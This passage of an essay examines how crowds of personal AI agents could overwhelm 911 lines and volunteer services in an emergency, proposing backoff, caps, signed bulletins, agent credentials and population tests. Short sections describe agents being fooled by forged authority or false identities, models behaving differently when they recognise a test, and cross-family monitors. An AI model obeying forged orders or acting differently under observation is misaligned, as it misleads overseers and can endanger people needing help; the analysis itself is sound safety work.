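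Some server maintenance software already uses a similar ladder. Perforce Workshop's *Safety Policy* has five levels, from logging a diagnosis to acting alone in approved cases. By default, the agent alerts a person, who then acts. One level up, the agent proposes an action and does nothing if nobody answers. That rule has to be reversed when the owner is unconscious, so that the agent calls for help if nobody answers.

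### Restraint against fast help

The case against restraint is strongest when an agent is the only witness to an emergency. For example, a delivery robot may film a stranger collapsing in an empty street while the operator's staff are busy with other alerts. In a cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10% for each minute without CPR or a defibrillator, so waiting ten minutes for permission could be fatal. Anthropic also holds that inaction has risks, writing that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'".

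Most of this conflict disappears if restraint applies only to agents that learned of the emergency from a public source, such as a bulletin. The exception should therefore cover anyone whose danger the agent detects directly, not just its user.

A wider exception will produce more false calls. Each one takes up a few minutes of a call taker's time on a quiet night, but during a surge it may delay an ambulance for someone who can't breathe. A 911 center could publish how busy it is, and agents could require stronger evidence before calling when the lines are full. No center is known to do this for agents, and the idea needs testing because a change in the published level would reach every agent at the same moment.

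Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) found in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* that language-model agents were safer when they could selectively quit a task. This is some evidence that an agent should stop when it is unsure and stopping is harmless, but it doesn't support stopping when a person's life depends on the agent continuing.

### Testing a crowd

Before releasing a model, a developer could measure the correlation between agents in a laboratory test with thousands of instances, a simulated phone line and many different bulletins. If 1% of bulletins contain a word that makes far more instances call, the developer needs to test about 300 bulletins for a 95% chance of including at least one such bulletin.

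With 2,000 instances for each bulletin, the test takes 600,000 runs. At five cents per run, that would cost $30,000, a small amount for a company that trains large models. But 2,000 instances can't rule out a surge. If none of them calls, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15% (at 95% confidence), or 150 calls from 100,000 agents. Lowering that limit to ten calls would take 30,000 instances for each bulletin.

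The published result should show the full distribution of call counts as well as the average, because a call center has to plan for the rare emergency that brings more than 1,000 calls.

Developers should run the test in two ways. Running instances separately, so that none can affect another, measures the habits that copies share. Running them together in a simulated city, where phone lines fill up and instances can read one another's posts, also measures repeated calls and herding. In both cases, models may behave differently if they recognize the test, and one developer can't easily include its competitors' agents.

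Nobody appears to run such a test yet. In August 2026, Anderson found almost no tests of groups of agents in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 had a few basic tests, and the only other one was a simulation in which agents compete in business.

### When every agent tries again

Clients usually retry failed requests. A *retry storm* is a surge of retries that keeps an overloaded service from recovering. According to the Amazon Web Services guide *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls*, retries work well when failures are rare or brief but can make overload worse, because each one takes up more of the server's time.

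Retries also multiply when a request passes through several programs that each retry. If one program retries a failed request twice, one request becomes three. If it sends those requests through a second program that also retries twice, the service at the end receives nine, as tianpan.co's *The Thundering Herd Behind Your 429s* (2026) points out. With *r* retries at each of *L* layers, one request can become up to (1 + r)^L. If an agent, its calling software and the phone service each retried twice, one 911 call could become 27. AWS therefore advises retrying at only one layer.

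The usual remedy is *exponential backoff*, in which a program doubles its waiting time after each failure, combined with *jitter*, which makes the waiting time random. One version is

wait after failure k = a random whole number of seconds from 1 to 2^k

Suppose 1,000 agents offer help through the city's volunteer page in the same second. The server can accept 100 offers a second, and refusing one takes a tenth as much work as accepting one. If *n* requests arrive, the number accepted, *a*, satisfies a + 0.1(n − a) = 100, so

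a = (100 − 0.1n) / 0.9, for n between 100 and 1,000

With 1,000 requests, *a* is zero, because the server spends all its capacity refusing requests and accepts none. If every agent retries after one second, the same thing happens each time. Backoff without jitter doesn't help either, because all 1,000 requests return together after 2 seconds, then after 4 more, then after 8 more. Adding jitter spreads out the retries, so the server can clear the backlog.

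| Seconds after the first attempt | Requests in that second | Accepted | Accepted so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 500 | 56 | 56 |
| 2 | 611 | 43 | 99 |
| 3 | 240 | 84 | 183 |
| 6 | 191 | 90 | 435 |
| 7 | 85 | 85 | 521 |
| 10 | 85 | 85 | 776 |
| 14 | 14 | 14 | 952 |

These figures are averages. From the seventh second on, the server can usually accept every request that arrives, and only a few agents wait longer than 25 seconds. Marc Brooker, an Amazon engineer, described the method in *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* (2015). It is now widely used, and according to a 2023 update, most of AWS's software development kits support it.

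Jitter spreads requests out but doesn't limit their number. During a long outage, agents keep trying, and each new request adds more retries. A *retry budget* limits these, for example by allowing a company's agents only one retry for every ten new requests. Even if every request fails, the load then rises by only a tenth, whereas two retries per request would triple it.

Random delays also do little to protect human call takers. If the 1,000 calls in the chlorine city arrived over an hour instead of five minutes, the 911 center would still receive calls at about 24 times its normal rate.

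### Google's outage of June 2025

A Google Cloud outage shows what happens when identical programs restart together. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from an affected customer, reprints Google's report. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, 2025, a policy change with blank fields entered the databases of Service Control, which checks whether each request to Google's cloud has permission. The change spread around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region.

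Google's engineers had built an off switch for the faulty part. They found the cause within 10 minutes, had the switch ready after about 25, and finished applying it within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, the restarting copies of Service Control overloaded the database they all depended on, because the program had no randomized backoff. Engineers had to limit how many copies started at a time and send some traffic to other databases. Recovery in one region took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

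Service Control isn't a language model, so the comparison with AI agents is an analogy, but the overload did come from many copies each doing something reasonable at the same moment. The outage also shows that an off switch can be too slow. Google had built one in advance, and it still took 40 minutes, eight times as long as the agents in the chlorine city need to place their calls.

Ordinary testing can miss such a fault. The new code had reached every region without failing because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger the fault. Google argues in its report that a more gradual switch-on would have exposed the fault in testing. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) questions how Google can know that, since the code ran for two weeks before anything went wrong. Months of normal use may likewise never reveal how an agent behaves in an emergency.

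### Caps, cut-offs and pauses

An operator can count how many of its agents are contacting one receiver and block further contact once the count reaches a set limit. With a cap of 20 calls about the chlorine leak, the operator would notify the 21st agent that the fire department already knows, and the agent would pass this on to its owner. Five companies with the same cap would still send 100 calls, so the city would have to set a total and divide it among them. In a draft for community groups at the World Wide Web Consortium, Di Maio proposes limits inside each agent on how often it acts and how many people it reaches. These limits help when a single agent acts too often, but they wouldn't reduce the number of calls if 100,000 agents each made one.

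If a cap on emergency calls from agents admits them in order of arrival, 20 agents whose owners are safe could fill it before another agent calls for an owner who can't breathe. Calls for an owner in danger must therefore bypass the cap.

A *circuit breaker* automatically stops requests after a certain number fail. After a pause, it lets one test request through and resumes traffic if that succeeds. AWS's *Retry with backoff pattern* recommends this for lasting faults, when retrying only makes the user wait longer.

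Cut-offs can also react to the wrong signal. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how, during the company's outage of October 20, 2025, health checks failed on working machines because their network settings hadn't arrived yet, and an automatic system took capacity out of service. Engineers turned the system off, and AWS has since decided to limit how much capacity the system can remove at once. In the chlorine city, a cut-off could make a similar mistake by treating a busy 911 line as a dead one and stopping every agent from calling, including those whose owners need an ambulance.

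That outage also shows why operators should rehearse a pause. Engineers had fixed the original fault by 2:25 a.m., but a system that manages AWS's servers then had so many leases to renew that they timed out before it finished. AWS had no set procedure for this, and its engineers tried several remedies before they began limiting new work and restarting machines at 4:14 a.m. The system recovered by 5:28, but the backlog then slowed another system until 10:36. Engineers started easing the limits at 11:23, and operations returned to normal at 1:50 p.m.

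An operator of personal agents would have to end a pause just as gradually, because 100,000 agents resuming together would create a second surge. The operator should also delete tasks that are no longer useful, such as offers of rides to people who have already left. The pause has to reach any agents that the paused ones have handed work to, as OpenAI's rules for stop-work requests require. It should block only contact with the overloaded receiver, so that an agent can still tell its owner which way the gas is drifting.

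Extra staff are useful where agents depend on people for answers, as Waymo's cars do. An operator could pay trained workers to be on call at home, but they would need to start within minutes. Reducing the number of questions, as Waymo's blackout marker does, is usually faster than bringing in staff.

### Requests that agents can read

With only the city's two-line warning, 100,000 agents have to work out what would help. A better bulletin would carry three kinds of message. A *needed* message would list 12 rides from named streets before 6:30 p.m. A *not needed* message would list blankets, trucks and calls about the smell of gas. A *stay away* message would name the bridge and the roads around the plant. Each message would need an incident number, area, expiry time and version number so that agents could tell a new leak from an update on the old one.

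Emergency services already have standard codes for much of what they would need to tell AI agents. The Common Alerting Protocol, an international format for public warnings, has fields for urgency, severity, certainty, area and expiry. It distinguishes real events from exercises and has a code for telling people to avoid a hazard. A companion standard for requesting equipment and staff has a message type for unsolicited offers. Agencies and warning systems use these formats, but an AI agent learns of an alert only if its phone or a news feed passes it on.

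A list of needs doesn't solve the problem of the 50 pickup trucks, because every agent reads the same number. A registry that assigns the rides would solve it. Without one, the city could run a lottery by including in its request the probability with which each agent should offer a ride. The city can choose that probability better than an agent can, and can change it as offers come in.

Mobile networks use random selection to limit overload. When an LTE cell is overloaded, it can broadcast a number between 0 and 1. Each phone draws a random number and connects only if that number is lower than the broadcast one. Otherwise, it waits for a partly random time before trying again. The network controls emergency calls separately, so it can hold back ordinary traffic while people still reach 911. This is the closest working example of what a city would need, although phones follow the rule automatically,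 while an AI agent may misread the request.

Keeping the lists current takes staff time when there is little to spare. An outdated *needed* message brings surplus help, and an outdated *not needed* message keeps useful help away. Expiry times limit both errors if someone renews the messages that are still true.

### One channel, and its authority

Agents should take these messages from one channel that proves who sent them. In the United States, FEMA's alert gateway checks a digital certificate before it passes an agency's warning to phones and broadcasters. A channel for agents could use the same kind of check, which a program can complete in a fraction of a second.

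A signed message can still be false, because a signature only proves who sent it. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false missile warning through the official system and took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones. A single channel can also fail during the disaster. Google took about an hour to post its first public report on its 2025 outage, because the outage had also taken down its status page. A city should keep a copy of its messages with a different provider.

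An agent might not have to obey even a genuine message. Under OpenAI's rules, text from web pages and other tools has no authority unless someone with authority delegates it. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions in such text as information. These rules protect users from hidden commands, but they also make a city's "stay away" message only advice. Developers would have to add a rule that agents follow signed messages from emergency services, and state which of the owner's instructions still take priority.

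### Whose agent is calling?

An agent identifier could show a recipient which company runs the agent, which instance it is and whose permission it has. A call taker could then merge five calls from one agent, or ask the operator of a malfunctioning fleet to pause it without blocking other operators' agents. A volunteer coordinator could check that the owner of a listed truck agreed to offer it.

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* proposes, among other safeguards, that an agent's actions be traceable to somebody. In 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its web requests so that websites could recognize them. The signature shows which company's agent is visiting, but not whether the agent's owner approved what it is doing. US phone companies also sign many calls to show that the number is genuine, but a call taker can't tell from this whether the voice belongs to a person.

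An agent would need a second credential to show whom it acts for, issued when the owner grants permission and limited to certain actions and dates. Linking credentials to verified people would make it much harder for an attacker to register 90,000 fake agents, but it would also create a record of who sought help and where. The credential could replace the owner's name with a code, with the operator revealing the name only when the receiver needs it.

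A 911 center can't require callers to provide an agent identifier, because most people in danger won't have one. It can give identified agents a separate line for routine reports, which would give agents a reason to identify themselves. An attacker could omit the identifier and pretend to be a person, so identifiers help manage honest agents but don't stop an attack.

### Forged orders

Someone could forge a *needed* message to send thousands of agents to the wrong place, or a *stay away* message to keep them from where they are needed. Agents may be easier to fool with a *stay away* message. Anthropic wants Claude to be wary of unverified claims of authority, but less so when the request is for more caution. Its example is a request to avoid cursing, which Claude would accept from anyone. In an emergency, however, a request for caution can do harm if it stops an agent from calling for an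 ambulance.

Forgery is a realistic concern. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks working with agents that had email accounts and could run commands on a computer, and sometimes tried to mislead them. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and others could be fooled by a false identity.

Signatures stop most forgeries, but an attacker might steal a key or break into an official's account, so there should also be limits on what any order can do. A stand-down order should never cancel a call to help somebody in immediate danger. It should also apply only to a small area or a single receiver, and expire after perhaps 30 minutes unless an official renews it. A forged order could then at most keep unneeded helpers, and a few needed ones, at home for half an hour. However, officials would have to spend time renewing genuine orders.

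### Would a mix of models help?

Using several models lowers the risk that all agents will respond the same way, but by less than the number of models suggests, because different models often react alike to the same cue. Different models can also depend on the same software. On February 27, 2026, a faulty change to one safety filter disrupted every version of Gemini on Google's cloud platform for an hour and 58 minutes, according to Google Cloud (2026). Running agents on five versions of Gemini would not have protected a city from this outage.

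Using a variety of models also has drawbacks, because each model needs its own population tests and may interpret a city's messages differently. Variety seems most useful for supervision. Anderson argues that the model monitoring a group of agents should come from a different family, so that whatever misleads the agents is less likely to mislead the monitor.

### Who pays for the extra capacity?

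If 1,000 agents call 911 within five minutes and each call takes two minutes, answering them all in that time takes 400 call takers. Keeping 400 on duty at all hours would require a city to employ about 1,700. At $80,000 each, they would cost around $134 million a year, or more than $1,300 for every agent in the city, which is far more than it costs to prevent unnecessary calls.

Fees on phone bills pay for much of the 911 system in the United States, so an owner in another state contributes nothing to the center that the agent calls. If taxpayers covered the difference, operators would have little reason to limit their agents. Cities have faced this problem with burglar alarms, and many charge owners for repeated false ones. A similar charge on operators for duplicate calls would encourage caps and better tests. If it applied to honest mistakes about an owner in danger, it would also encourage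 operators to block doubtful calls, including some for owners who need an ambulance. The charge should therefore cover only calls that repeat public news.

### Can rules for cars govern software?

Some of California's robotaxi rules would also work well for AI agents. A company that runs a million personal agents could staff a hotline for emergency officials and keep the ability to redirect or stop its agents, as robotaxi companies must.

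Orders that clear an area wouldn't work on AI agents, because an agent can overload a call center from anywhere. An order for agents should instead name the phone number, website or inbox they must leave alone. A two-minute delay is also too long when a surge lasts five minutes, so the company's software would have to apply the order automatically, and a person would check it afterwards.

The larger difference is that a company is responsible for every robotaxi, but not for every agent. Anyone with a suitable computer can run an agent on a model with downloadable weights, and hotlines and permits don't cover that agent. If 95% of the city's agents obeyed a stand-down order and the other 5,000 called 911, the center would still receive five times its normal daily number of calls. Emergency services will therefore need their own filters for duplicate calls, however good the rules for operators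 become.
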